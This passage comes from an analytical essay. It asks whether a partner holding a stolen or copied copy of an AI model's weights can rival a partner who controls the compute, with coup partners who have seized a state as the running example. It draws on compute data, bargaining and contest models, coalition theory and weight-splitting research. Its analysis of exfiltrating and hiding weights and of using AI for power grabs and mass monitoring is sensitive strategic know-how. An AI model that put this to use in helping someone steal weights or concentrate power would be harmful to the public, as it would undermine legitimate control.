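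A can also use its chips to make a better model, where B can hardly compete. Mistral trained Large 4 from scratch on 3,800 of Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips, according to Lautier. If this took only a month, eight of the same chips would need about 40 years, even if the training run fitted into their memory, which it would not. A has enough chips for 57 clusters the size of Mistral's.

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI development, found that final training runs took less than half of total spending on research compute at three companies, including the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai. Much of the rest goes to experiments to work out how to do the final run. Companies that follow others should in theory need fewer experiments. MiniMax's figures fit this idea but Z.ai's don't, so Epoch AI calls the evidence inconclusive.

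A cannot run the current model on chips it is using for experiments. If A puts half its site into training a successor, it can run only 4 million instances instead of 8 million until the work is done. B has no prospect of training a successor, so it does not face this choice.

### Why a copy ages

B's file will contain the same weights a year from now, and the model will answer the same questions as well as before. But by then B's rivals will have better models, and the software, defenses and habits that B hoped to get around will have changed.

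A copy of a model's weights can fall behind the developer's version within weeks. Mistral released a preview of Mistral Large 4 on October 6 and spent the next three weeks on reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training adjusts the weights to favor what worked. The model's score on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of carrying out tasks by typing commands into a computer, rose from 28% to 41%. A partner who copied the weights on October 6 and then lost contact with the company would have had a noticeably weaker model than Mistral's by the end of the month.

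In July 2026 the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis ranked Kimi K3, a Chinese model, third in the world. By mid-September it had fallen to ninth because Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and SpaceXAI had released new models, as The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026) reports.

A copied model also falls behind the best models faster than it used to. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, rose almost twice as fast in the latest two years it covers as in the two years before. The speedup roughly coincides with the arrival of reasoning models and heavier use of reinforcement learning.

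B could try to improve its copy with reinforcement learning, but that now takes a lot of compute. Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI* puts reinforcement learning and related techniques at more than half of American companies' compute, up from a twentieth in early 2024. With eight chips, B could teach the model a few specialized skills but could not keep up with a laboratory that devotes tens of thousands of chips to this training.

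### The case for the small server

Three hundred instances can still do a lot of work. Each one writes about 15 words a second, or well over a million words a day. If the model were as good as a competent lawyer, analyst or programmer, B's single server would be equivalent to a fair-sized government department, and B would not have to persuade any of its staff to stay loyal. Many tasks need far fewer instances, and A's 8 million would not make B's work on those tasks any worse. For example, drafting a constitution, looking for the weak point in A's legal position or working out which generals are unhappy might take a dozen instances a few days.

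The same server will also do more over time as software improves. Six months after the first benchmark results for its GB300 racks, NVIDIA reported up to 2.7 times as many tokens per second from the same hardware and power. That is a chip seller's best case, on systems of 72 chips. If B still got the full benefit, it could run about 800 instances instead of 300 on the same chips. A would gain at least as much, so B's share of compute would stay the same, but B could now do a task that needs 500 instances.

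New models lower the hardware requirement much further. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* converts some of the results into a 16- to 26-fold annual fall in the cost of reaching a given benchmark score. The commenter thinks this overstates real progress but that a threefold fall is too low. Even at a threefold annual fall, eight chips could do two years from now what takes 72 today.

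B benefits from this only if it replaces its copy, because much of the saving comes from newer models that do the same work with fewer operations. B can download these newer models. *Open models lag closed models by 4 months* compares the best open-weight and closed models on the Epoch Capabilities Index. For each open model, it measures how much earlier the best closed model had reached a score that the open model plausibly matches, allowing for uncertainty in the scores. The lag averages four months, or six if the open model's score has to be strictly higher. At any given date, the best open model scores about 8 points below the best closed one, with a 90% confidence interval of 7 to 11.

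This limits how long the original copy is valuable to B. If B's file was at the frontier when A cut B off, a free model would probably be about as good after four to six months, and B would do better to switch. B would then stay some months behind the best closed models, without having to train anything, for as long as other companies kept publishing theirs.

That last condition might not hold, because the open models come from companies with a great deal of their own compute, and a government under A's control might stop those companies or block the downloads. The published lag may also be an underestimate, because it is based on release dates and some closed laboratories keep their strongest models to themselves for months, as A presumably would.

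### A sixteenth of the compute, half a year behind

Competition between American and Chinese AI companies is the best evidence of how much having less compute holds a rival back. Chinese models are usually said to be about six months behind with a sixteenth of the compute. On its own, that would suggest that compute matters much less than the infrastructure position supposes.

The six-month figure holds up fairly well. Epoch AI finds that the gap has averaged seven months since 2023 and has stayed between four and 14. It measures how long ago American models scored as well as Chinese ones do now. scaling01 points out in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that how long Chinese companies will need to reach today's frontier is a separate question, and a harder one because it depends on their future compute and talent.

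The figure of one-sixteenth comes from the Institute for Progress, an American think tank. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* reports it as the ratio of computing power between the top Chinese and American laboratories, including what the Chinese ones rent abroad. 80,000 Hours gives the same ratio for the two countries as a whole and adds that the United States makes about 50 times as much AI computing power as China. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* uses a fivefold American advantage and a lag of three to six months, and notes that both countries divide their chips among many companies. Of these different measures, the ratio between leading laboratories is the closest to the ratio between A and B.

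Sixteen times the compute should produce a longer lead than six months. The Institute for Progress expects about 13 months, based on how capabilities have grown with compute in the past. If the lag grows with the logarithm of the compute ratio, each doubling adds about 3¼ months, since 16 is four doublings. A partner with a third of A's compute would be about five months behind, and one with a tenth about 11. The formula does not work for B's single server. It gives a lag of four years for a 27,500-fold gap, but eight chips could not train a frontier model in any useful time.

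#### What distillation contributes

The institute attributes the missing 6.5 months to distillation. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies, defines this as training one model on another's outputs so that it learns to reproduce the other's knowledge and abilities. By the same logarithmic rule, 6.5 months corresponds to two doublings, which is why 80,000 Hours likens distillation to giving Chinese companies four times as many chips.

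DeepSeek's experiments show that distillation can work very well. According to the Hindustan Times article, DeepSeek raised one of its small models' score on a mathematics test from 14.6% to 45.8% by training it on 800,000 examples written by its most powerful model. Anthropic says that five Chinese companies collected more than 180 million messages from its models in five months. Saif Khan, of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft in Washington, estimates that without distillation the gap could almost double.

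Some in the field doubt that distillation is so important. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (Beren, 2026) argues that developers mostly use distilled data to prepare a model for reinforcement learning, and that the large gains come afterward. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* finds that the benefits vary widely, with large gains for some abilities. ChinaTalk acknowledges that the institute's estimate rests on scarce evidence, but suspects that the full benefit of following the Americans is larger than 6.5 months. Followers can also buy older training data cheaply and avoid methods that others have already found useless. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* gives the example of a small academic team that came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2 within seven months of its release, but doubts that such spillovers are enough to close the gap.

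B already has a full copy of the current model's weights, which is better than the imitation it could get through distillation. Distillation could help B with A's next model, but only if B could send that model a great many questions, and A would have good reason to refuse them. Anthropic says its latest safeguards have cut the data that distillers collect by 90–99%, although it expects distillers to find ways around them. If A used its new model only inside its own government, B might get no answers to learn from.

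Distillation also leaves the follower dependent on the leader. Zhang Yiming, the founder of ByteDance, banned his AI division from distilling other companies' models. According to a Chinese report cited in AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap*, he reasoned that copying Claude could keep narrowing the gap but would hardly ever put ByteDance ahead.

#### What rented chips contribute

Chinese companies get much of their compute from American chips, which 80,000 Hours expects to provide about two-thirds of China's AI computing power by the end of 2027. They buy some of these chips legally and smuggle others, but their largest source is rented time in foreign data centers, mostly in Malaysia and Singapore. In 2025, four engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives because sending their training data over the internet could have taken months. They had rented about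 300 servers there and planned to fly home with the finished model.

B could do something similar with its weights file. If B rented 300 servers like the one in the example, it could run about 90,000 instances, which would be a much more serious rival to A than the 300 instances on one server. But B would depend on the servers' owner, and A could pressure the owner or the owner's government.

Something like this has begun to happen to Chinese companies. According to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, the US Commerce Department has tightened its rules on renting chips to them, and the developer Zhipu has reportedly delayed new models as a result. The article suggests that the gap could grow to nine months as distillation also becomes harder. The estimate is early and relies on press reports, but a growing gap is what we would expect if the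 infrastructure position is right.

A few months earlier, the evidence pointed the other way. The Next Web's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* reported in July 2026 that Bloomberg Intelligence had measured the smallest performance gap so far, down from an average of 10–15% over the previous year. Neither report is strong evidence on its own, because benchmarks differ, new models arrive irregularly, and a single strong release can move the figure for a while.

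The comparison with Chinese laboratories is less reassuring for B than the headline figures suggest. Those laboratories have stayed close with a sixteenth of the compute partly because they could query American models and rent American chips. They also have thousands of skilled researchers and far more than eight chips. B would have few of these advantages if A had cut off B's access to models, chip rental companies and staff.

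### Wider access and a moving frontier

Falling training costs help both the leading developer and those behind it. Konstantin Pilz, Lennart Heim and Nicholas Brown distinguish an *access effect*, where more people can afford a given level of performance, from a *performance effect*, where each developer gets more performance from the compute it already has. If training becomes ten times cheaper, a laboratory with $10 million can train a model that used to cost $100 million, and a laboratory with $1 billion can train one that would have cost $10 billion, which nobody could afford before.

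Data from 2025 and 2026 show that access has widened but followers have not caught the leader. Open-weight models reach the level of closed ones within months, and four B200 chips can run a trillion-parameter model. But Epoch AI also finds that every model at the frontier since 2023 has come from the United States, where the largest compute budgets are, and that the frontier has been advancing faster. Distillation lets followers benefit from the leader's spending as well as from lower costs.

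Heim's *Chinese AI Will Match America's* (2025) applied similar reasoning to China and the United States. Heim expected Chinese models to match American ones that year, which did not happen on Epoch AI's measure. His main argument was that matching them would matter less than people thought. He compared compute to factory equipment, since a company with few production lines can still make an excellent product, but not in large numbers.

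DeepSeek has since been in much the same position as B. It developed V4 Pro, a strong model, and has the weights, but the Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* reports that, by the company's own account, it lacked the chips to serve the model to most customers.

### Which tasks follow compute share

Whether B needs A's compute depends on how much of the work has to happen at once and on whether A is working against B.

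A copy of the weights is nearly all B needs for a task with a fixed size and an answer B can use once. Examples include legal advice, a negotiating strategy, the analysis of a captured archive, many scientific calculations, and publishing the weights. If a task needs 50 instances for a week, B's server can do it, and A's extra compute doesn't matter unless A can use it to make the result worthless.

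Continuous work over a whole population depends much more on a partner's share of compute. If monitoring one person's messages takes a twentieth of an instance's time, B could watch 6,000 people, enough for a ministry, while A could watch about 160 million. With the same weights, B could answer citizens' requests, run a tax office or manage factories for a town, while A could do so for a large country.

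Research toward a better model depends even more on compute, because below a certain amount of hardware B cannot do it at all and has to rely on what other companies publish.

Contests are the hardest to classify. If B looks for flaws in A's computer systems, one may be enough, and B's 300 instances might find it. But A can have millions of instances examine the same systems first and repair what they find. B's chance then depends on how many flaws A has missed and how quickly A can fix the ones it knows about, which may depend more on A's bureaucracy than on its chips.

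## Formal models of bargaining and betrayal when one asset is copyable

When a job is too big for B's own server, B has to make a deal with A, fight A or give up the job. Economists have theories about how partners divide the proceeds of joint work, how rivals fare in a fight, and when the members of a ruling group turn on each other. The economists were not writing about AI, so applying their theories to A, B and C goes beyond what they claimed.

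### Dividing the proceeds of a joint job

Suppose A has all the chips, and a job pays 1 if somebody runs the model on enough of them and nothing otherwise. In 1953 Lloyd Shapley proposed a rule for dividing such a payoff, now called the Shapley value. Hart and Moore (1990) explain it in *Property Rights and the Nature of the Firm* by imagining that the partners arrive one at a time, with every order equally likely. Each partner receives the amount their arrival adds to the payoff, averaged over all the orders.

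If only B has the weights, the job becomes possible once both A and B have arrived. Each is the later of the two half the time, so A and B get 1/2 each and C gets nothing.

Now suppose B and C both have the weights. The three can arrive in six orders. In the four where A is not first, B or C is already there, and A's arrival makes the job possible. In the two where A is first, the credit goes to whichever of B and C comes next. If A also has a copy, A can do the job alone, whatever the order.

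| Who has the weights | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| B and C | 2/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 |
| A, B and C | 1 | 0 | 0 |

If B gives C a copy, B's payoff falls from 1/2 to 1/6, and B and C together get only 1/3. The difference goes to A, who can play them off against each other. If nine people other than A had the weights, A would get 90% and each of them about 1%.

B and C could recover some of this by negotiating as one party. They would then get 1/2 between them, or 1/4 each. But either could go to A privately and offer to work for less, and if they kept undercutting each other, A would end up with nearly everything. The Shapley value is therefore fairly generous to the people with copies. The Banzhaf–Coleman index, another rule that Hart and Moore mention, would give A 3/5 and the others 1/5 each, once rescaled to add up to 1.

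This is the purest case of the infrastructure position, and it depends on A having all the chips. Suppose instead that all three have the weights, and A has 60% of the group's compute, B 25% and C 15%. What each can demand then depends on how much compute the job needs.

| Share of the compute the job needs | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51–60% | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 61–75% | 2/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 |
| 76–85% | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
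| 86–100% | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |

C has only a quarter of A's chips but equal bargaining power over the largest jobs, because they can't be done without C. Training a new model might be such a job. If a job can be any size, and every chip adds the same amount to its value, each partner gets what its own chips produce. A partner's compute share is therefore a good guide to its bargaining power for divisible work, such as answering citizens' requests, but a poor one for all-or-nothing projects.

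### Who should own things that are useless apart

Hart and Moore used the Shapley value to explain why some assets belong to the same firm. In their theory, an owner's only right is to keep other people from using the asset. They show that this right also gives the owner some influence over people, because workers who need a machine will try to please whoever can lock them out of it.

Their main example is a yacht. A chef can spend 100 on learning a cuisine that is worth 240 to a rich passenger, but the skill is useless anywhere else, and nobody can write a contract for it in advance. If the skipper owns the yacht, the chef will have to bargain with both the skipper and the passenger. A three-way split gives the chef 80, which does not cover the cost, so the chef doesn't learn the cuisine. If the passenger owns the yacht, the chef has to bargain only with the passenger, because other skippers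 are easy to find. The chef then gets 120, which makes learning the cuisine worthwhile.

Suppose B is a researcher who could make the model better at some task, at the same cost and for the same gain as in the chef's case. If A has the data center and C has the only copy of the weights, B needs both of them and expects 80. If everyone has the weights, B needs only A and expects 120. Copying can therefore make B more willing to work, because C can no longer hold B up, although A still can.

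Hart and Moore also prove that if two assets are productive only when used together, the same person or group should control both. In their example, a chef owns a yacht's galley and a skipper owns its hull, so the passenger has to reach a deal with both of them, and the chef has to reach one with the skipper. If the chef owned the whole yacht, the chef and the passenger would have more reason to invest, and the skipper would have no less. Weights and compute are also of little use apart, so by this reasoning one partner should control both. This most productive arrangement leaves B and C with nothing to bargain with. Copying produces it without anyone deciding on it, because once A has its own copy of the weights, A controls a complete pair, however many other copies exist.

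The theory does not quite fit an asset that people can copy. Hart and Moore assume that if the partners split into two camps, at most one camp controls any given asset, but both camps can have the weights. Hart and Moore also rule out secret transfers between partners. B could secretly send C the weights, and A might not find out until C no longer needed A's permission to use them.

They also show that no more than one person should have a veto over an asset, because each extra veto gives someone else the power to hold up the work. This seems to count against the dual keys that Britain and the United States used for the Thor missiles. However, their aim is to encourage investment, whereas partners who fear betrayal might accept some lost output in exchange for a veto. They add that the result may fail when people invest in physical assets, as A, B and C would if they built a data center together.

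Perhaps the biggest gap in this theory is that nobody betrays anyone. It assumes that bargaining uses up no time or resources, and that the partners always reach the most productive deal and keep it. Hart and Moore, in *Incomplete Contracts and Ownership*, later called this kind of approach restrictive and began work on a theory in which people with a deal available to them still end up worse off than they could be. An ordinary firm that breaks a deal can be sued, but when partners have just seized a state, there may be no court that could rule against A.

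### The odds in a fight

Gordon Tullock, an economist who studied lobbying, gave a simple formula for contests in which more resources help but do not guarantee a win. If A commits resources *c*ₐ and B commits *c*ᵦ, then A's chance of winning is

*p*ₐ = *c*ₐ*ʳ* / (*c*ₐ*ʳ* + *c*ᵦ*ʳ*)

With more contestants, the denominator is the sum of one term for each. Hirshleifer (1989) points out in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions* that *p* can also stand for the share of the prize that A wins. The exponent *r* measures how decisive an advantage in resources is. The table gives A's chance of winning when A has 70% of the compute and B has 30%, and when A has 27,500 times as many chips as B, as in the earlier example.

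| *r* | A has 70%, B has 30% | A has 27,500 times B's compute |
|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.99 |
| 1 | 0.70 | over 0.9999 |
| 2 | 0.84 | over 0.9999 |
| 3 | 0.93 | over 0.9999 |

In these terms, the claim that a few nuclear weapons are as good as thousands amounts to a very low *r*. *Contest functions* (Jia, Skaperdas and Vaidya, 2013) explains that as *r* approaches zero, the contest becomes a lottery in which effort doesn't affect the odds. *r* would have to be about 0.04 for B's single server to have even a 40% chance against A's whole site. With 30% of the compute, B has the same chance at *r* = 0.5. The parity position is therefore much easier to defend when each partner has a sizeable data center than when one has kept only a server in a basement.

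A low *r* does not bring peace on its own. Suppose A gets 70% of the spoils in peacetime and B gets 30%. If they fight, each has an even chance of winning everything, but the fight destroys a fifth of the spoils. Each side can then expect 40% from fighting, so A prefers peace but B would gain by attacking. B prefers peace only if a fight would destroy more than two-fifths of the spoils. Waltz similarly thought nuclear weapons kept the peace by making war ruinous. If B's copy evens the odds without threatening such destruction, A may have to give B a larger share to keep B from fighting.

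At *r* = 3, A has an incentive to fight. Its chance of winning is 0.93, so even if the fight destroys a fifth of the prize, A can expect 74% of the original, slightly more than it already has. At *r* = 1, neither side gains from a fight, because each side's peacetime share already equals its chance of winning.

The exponent also affects how much the partners would spend on an arms race. In Tullock's contest, two evenly matched rivals who can choose their effort each spend *r*/4 of the prize's value, provided that *r* is no more than 2. Together they spend half of the prize's value at *r* = 1, but only 2% at *r* = 0.04, because more chips would hardly improve their odds. If neither A nor B hurried to buy chips, that would be one sign that they believed in parity.

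#### Why nobody knows the exponent

Nobody has measured *r* for a struggle between people who have the same AI model, and measuring it would be hard. Jia and colleagues found only a small literature that estimates contest formulas from data. Researchers usually cannot observe effort, so they use stand-ins such as the number of soldiers or casualties. The three most common formulas fit the data about equally well, although their theoretical consequences differ.

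The exponent may differ from one contest to another. An attempt to win over a whole population could have a high *r*, because every extra instance reaches more people, while a search for one embarrassing document could have a low one. One partner's resources can also be more effective than the other's. Jia and colleagues describe a version of the formula in which each side's effort has its own multiplier. If A's newer model makes each of its chips twice as effective as B's, then with *r* = 1 A's chance rises from 0.70 to 0.82.

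Hirshleifer argued that in some contests the outcome depends on the difference between the two sides' resources rather than on their ratio. The formula is then *p*ₐ = 1 / (1 + *e*^(*k*(*c*ᵦ − *c*ₐ))), where *k* measures how much each extra unit matters. He expected this version to suit fights in which there are places to hide, information is poor and the winner gets tired or distracted. A side that commits nothing loses everything under the ratio formula but keeps some chance under the difference formula, because finding and taking all the spoils takes resources even when nobody resists. This seems to fit B's position after a defeat, when it has no chips but has the file hidden in several places.

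The two formulas give different results when both partners' hardware grows in proportion. Set *k* at 0.04, and let A have 70 units of compute and B 30. The difference formula gives A a 0.83 chance of winning. If both partners then increase their compute tenfold, their shares stay the same, and so do the odds under the ratio formula. Under the difference formula, B's chance falls from 0.17 to about one in nine million. B would therefore be unwise to assume that a constant share of compute guarantees constant odds.

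The difference formula also makes peace easier to explain. If neither side commits anything in Tullock's contest, either can win outright by committing the smallest amount, so Hirshleifer concluded that peace could never last there. In his version, the smallest amount improves the odds only slightly, which may not be enough to justify committing it. One side may also give in, as in his example where the prize is worth 400 to one player and 100 to the other. The first commits about 66 and the second commits nothing but still has a 6.7% chance of winning. B might likewise commit nothing if A wanted to rule and B mostly wanted to be left alone.

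The ratio formula has a further drawback when there are three partners. *Contest success functions* (Skaperdas 1996) derives it from a few basic assumptions, the key one being that the odds between two contestants do not depend on who else is competing. A's odds against B would then be the same whether or not C took part, but in a small ruling group, C's choice of side may well decide the outcome.

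### When two partners can remove the third

*Coalition Formation in Political Games* (Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin, 2006), which appeared in 2008 as *Coalition Formation in Non-Democracies*, deals most directly with who sides with whom. In its model, each person has a fixed amount of power, and any subgroup with more than half of the group's power can permanently expel the rest. Nobody can make a binding promise, so people who have just expelled somebody together may turn on each other next. A group is self-enforcing if no subgroup is both strong enough to expel the others and safe from further expulsions afterwards.

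Two partners with different amounts of power are never safe, because the stronger one simply expels the weaker. This is what protects a group of three. Let power be proportional to compute, and give A 40%, B 35% and C 25%. Any two of them could expel the third:

- A and B could expel C, but A would then expel B.
- A and C could expel B, but A would then expel C.
- B and C could expel A, but B would then expel C.

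In each pair, the weaker partner expects the stronger one to betray it, so it refuses to join. Nobody has more than half the power, so nobody can act alone either, and the three stay together. Acemoglu and colleagues conclude that juntas of three should be more common than juntas of two.

If each partner instead has exactly a third, A and B can still expel C. Afterwards neither has more than half, so neither can expel the other. The three-way partnership is therefore unstable, because equal shares remove the fear of being expelled next that had made everyone cautious.

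Taken literally, this result is very fragile. If the shares are 34, 33.5 and 32.5, every pair has a stronger member again, and the group is stable. But hardly anyone with 34 units of power would start a fight against a partner with 33.5. Suppose that expelling people takes at least 55% of the remaining power instead of a bare majority. Two nearly equal partners are then safe from each other, and together they can still expel the third. Even the 40–35–25 group becomes unstable, because A has only 53% of the power in a pair with B, so it could not expel B afterwards. The danger of equality is therefore fairly general when an attacker wants a comfortable margin, as most would. It disappears only when two partners together cannot expel a third, which for three equals means a threshold above two-thirds.

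The same reasoning applies to larger groups. Among partners with nearly equal power and a bare-majority rule, a group of four is unstable because three of them can expel the fourth and then be safe. Groups of five and six are unstable for the same reason. A group of seven is stable because any majority that could expel the rest would have four, five or six members and would itself be unstable.

Acemoglu and colleagues also show that the strongest partner can still be expelled. Suppose a fourth partner, D, joins, and the shares are 41 for A, 25 for B, 19 for C and 15 for D. The three weaker partners together have 59, enough to expel A, and the group they then form is stable. B and C could instead have kept A and dropped D, but each has a larger say in a group without A.

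This theory treats the larger side as certain to win, which is the same as assuming a very high *r* in Tullock's formula. With a lower *r*, two partners are less likely to turn on the third. Suppose two of three equal partners pool their compute against the third and split the winnings. At *r* = 1 they win two times in three, so each expects a third of the prize, which is what they had before. At *r* = 2 each expects 40%, and at *r* = 0.5 only 29%. So if *r* is 1 or lower, three equals have no reason to attack each other, even if fighting uses up and destroys nothing. The parity position can be right about the peace in that case, but the peace depends on victory being uncertain, because equal shares alone would not be enough.

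### What could upset the balance

The 40–35–25 group is stable only if everyone knows the shares. Suppose A and B each privately believe they have a 60% chance of beating the other. Both would then expect more from expelling C and fighting each other than from keeping their current shares, although they cannot both be right. Compute is easier to measure than loyalty, but each partner might have compute that the others don't know about.

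Shares of compute also change. If B's and C's compute stays the same while A's grows from 40 units to more than 60, A has a majority and no longer needs either of them. B and C can foresee this, and together they have enough compute to stop A today. But once A is gone, B could expel C, so C may prefer to wait, even though waiting ends just as badly for C. Acemoglu and colleagues keep each person's power fixed, so this problem can't arise in their model.

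The outcome also depends on whether the winners can divide the loser's chips. If A and B expel C from the 40–35–25 group and give 10 of C's 25 units to A and 15 to B, they end up with 50 each and neither can expel the other, so a pair that was unsafe becomes safe. This is difficult because A has to let B take the larger share while A is still stronger.

A promise that A and B could both rely on would also work, and would be just as bad for C. The three partners hold together because no two of them can trust each other. Anything that let A and B commit credibly to each other, such as a technical lock on the data center that required both of them, could leave C exposed unless C was part of it.

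Rulers also have enemies outside the ruling group. *The Political Economics of Non-democracy* (Egorov and Sonin, 2026), a survey of research on dictatorships, lists mass protests and revolutions among the dangers, alongside palace coups and the breakdown of the ruler's support coalition. Whether an outside threat holds the partners together depends on its size. Suppose outsiders could overthrow any group with 60 units or less. A can't rule alone with 40, so A would not expel a last remaining partner. A and B are therefore a safe pair, as are A and C, so one of the three can go. A would probably keep C, who is weaker and could claim less of the spoils. If the outsiders could overthrow any group with 75 units or less, all three partners would need each other.

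Finally, power may not be proportional to compute. Egorov and Sonin note that dictators often give jobs that require competence to political loyalists, and a data center run by A's loyalists might get less out of its chips than one run by people chosen for competence. A partner who has the weights may also have some power that does not depend on chips, for instance because they can threaten to publish the weights.

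This last possibility is the best argument for the parity position. Suppose A has 70% of the compute, B 20% and C 10%. On compute alone, A can expel both of them. Now add 50 points to each partner's power for having a copy of the weights. The totals become 120, 70 and 60, so A no longer has a majority and the three are stable. B and C are each still much weaker than A, but stability only requires them to be stronger than A together, which in this case means a copy must be worth more than 40 points. If a partner had only one server and a copy, the copy would need to be worth about as much as A's entire data center.

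### Diamonds, oil fields and data centers

Research on civil wars offers some evidence about how the kind of wealth at stake affects the fighting. Political scientists call a resource lootable if a few people without much equipment can take and sell it. Diamonds in a riverbed and opium poppies are lootable, but offshore oil is not.

Philippe Le Billon's *The Political Ecology of War* (2001) sorts resources in two other ways, by whether they are concentrated or scattered and by how far they are from the capital. He associates concentrated resources with coups when they are near the capital and with attempts to secede when they are distant. He associates scattered resources with rebellion when they are near and with warlords when they are distant. A data center is a highly concentrated resource, so on his scheme partners would fight over one near the capital by trying to take over the government,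 while someone who controlled a remote one might try to secede with it.

In *What Do We Know About Natural Resources and Civil War?* (2004), Michael Ross reviewed 14 cross-country statistical studies and a number of case studies. He concluded that oil makes civil war more likely, especially separatist war. Gemstones and drugs did not seem to make wars more likely to start, but they tended to prolong existing ones. This may be because they let the weaker side keep paying its fighters.

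Weights look lootable, like diamonds, since one person can carry them out of the building, while data centers look more like oil fields. If the comparison holds, the data center would give A and B a reason to fight, and copies of the weights would make it harder for either of them to end the fight, because B could lose every building and still start again with rented chips. But a looted diamond can be sold as it is, whereas B has to find hardware before earning anything from the weights, unless B sells them and gives up exclusive access.

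Richard Snyder's *Does Lootable Wealth Breed Disorder?* (2006) compares Sierra Leone, where the state lost control of the diamond trade and collapsed into civil war, with Burma, where the military government became more secure while opium remained plentiful. He attributes the difference to whether rulers could set up arrangements that gave them a share of the income. Burma's rulers made deals with armed groups in the drug trade, which gave both sides something to lose. A might similarly keep B loyal by letting B run its copy of the weights in the data center for profit. B would then have a reason to protect the data center for as long as A allowed this.

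The statistical evidence is weaker than these examples might suggest. Paul Collier and Anke Hoeffler made the link between commodity exports and civil war famous, but Ross described it as not robust, and James Fearon then found in 2005 that it was fragile. Christa Brunnschweiler and Erwin Bulte argued in 2009 that the causation may run the other way, because war drives out other industries and leaves a country dependent on resource extraction.

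AI assets also differ from diamonds and oil in two ways. Looting a diamond deprives the mine's owner of it, but copying the weights leaves A's file intact, so A has less reason to pursue B over the file itself than over what B might do with it. Oil in the ground does not deteriorate, so an oil field can still be worth fighting over after ten years of war. Chips lose much of their value in a few years, so a partner that expected a long fight over the data center would have to expect the machines to be outdated by the time it won.

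## Technical schemes that tie weights to hardware or divide them

So far B has been able to take a complete, working copy of the model. If a technical scheme could prevent that, weights would be excludable, as chips are, and A might no longer be the only partner with something to withhold. Engineers have tried dividing a model among several holders, encrypting it so that several people must agree to its use, and making it run only on approved chips.

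Any such scheme has to be in place before anyone gets an ordinary copy of the weights, because it can't restrict a copy that B has already hidden. A, B and C would therefore have to agree on it early. They would also have to account for whoever trains the model, since that party normally ends up with the whole file.

### Splitting a model between two holders

A neural network passes data through a series of layers, each with its own weights, so the simplest scheme gives different partners different layers. Martic, Leike and colleagues (2018), most of them at Google's DeepMind, wanted two parties to be able to share a model so that neither could use or train it without the other. In *Scaling Shared Model Governance via Model Splitting*, they tested how secure splitting the layers this way would be.

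In their example, Alice holds the first layer and Bob holds the rest. Alice runs the input through her layer and sends the resulting numbers to Bob, who finishes the calculation. During training, Bob also sends back the corrections that Alice needs to adjust her weights. Splitting the model adds little computation, since the arithmetic is the same.

Bob could still try to train a replacement for Alice's layer. Martic and colleagues call this the model-completion problem, and they assumed a well-equipped cheat, who has all the original training data and every weight except the missing ones. They measured how hard the problem is as a ratio:

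hardness(*α*) = expected cost of retraining to level *α* / cost of first reaching level *α*

Retraining is measured in training steps, using the fastest method available. At *α* = 1 the repaired model matches the original's best performance, and at *α* = 0.9 it has regained 90% of the improvement that training produced. A hardness of 0 means that Bob can replace the missing part without any retraining, and 1 means that replacing it takes as many steps as training from scratch.

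In each experiment, the researchers trained a model, replaced one layer or block with fresh random numbers, and retrained it. They used two image classifiers trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs, and three programs that learn by trial and error, two playing Atari video games and one exploring the 3D levels of DeepMind Lab. The hardness of restoring full performance varied with the layer wiped, and the table gives the median.

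| Model | Task | Hardness at *α* = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | ImageNet | 0.39–0.44 |
| ResNet50 | ImageNet | 0.34–0.36 |
| A3C | Atari | 0.11–0.66 |
| Rainbow, with the trained player's saved experience | Atari | 0.39–0.52 |
| Rainbow, without it | Atari | 0.70–0.71 |
| IMPALA | DeepMind Lab | 0.39–0.51 |

Martic and colleagues put this at about 40% of the original training compute in many settings. An imperfect repair often took much less. ResNet50 regained 90% of its improvement in 2–15% of the steps it first needed to reach that level. A partner who had just lost access to the best model might be content with that.

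The size of the missing part had surprisingly little effect on how much training it took to restore. A3C's first layer held less than 1% of its weights but took 66% of the original training to restore, while a later layer with 93% of the weights took only 33%. B might therefore gain useful leverage over the others by holding a very small piece of the model, if it was the right piece. The Rainbow results suggest that B would also have to guard records of the trained model in use, because those records make the missing piece easier to rebuild.

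Martic and colleagues stress that these figures are upper limits on the difficulty, since somebody may find a faster way to retrain. The ImageNet results are also almost the same for every layer, perhaps partly because the retraining schedule was fixed. The models were tiny by current standards. AlexNet had about 26 million parameters, and Mistral Large 4 has 40,000 times as many.

Even if the 40% figure held for a modern model, splitting the model would stop B from leaving with it but would hardly stop A from carrying on without B. If 3,800 chips trained Mistral Large 4 in a month, as assumed earlier, 40% of that work would take the same chips 12 days. A has 57 times as many chips and could in principle do it in about five hours, while B, with eight chips, would need 16 years.

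### Later tests with language models

*Unextractable Protocol Models* is the closest later test on language models. It considers a large pool of strangers who train and run a model together, each holding a few consecutive layers. A participant could collect every part by repeatedly leaving and rejoining under new names, so the design keeps changing the parts. At regular intervals, one participant multiplies the weights at the end of its part by a random matrix *T*, and the next participant multiplies the weights at the start of its part by the inverse, *T*⁻¹. The matrices cancel out, so the model behaves as before. Both participants then delete *T*, and parts from different dates no longer fit together.

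The researchers tested this on models with 0.5 billion and about 1 billion parameters. Ten thousand rounds of changes left the models' accuracy at predicting text practically unchanged, and running a round every 30 seconds slowed them by 3%. Someone with a full set of mismatched parts needed at least 60% of the tokens used in training from scratch to make them work together. Martic's problem was slightly different because one part was missing altogether, but the result was similar in size.

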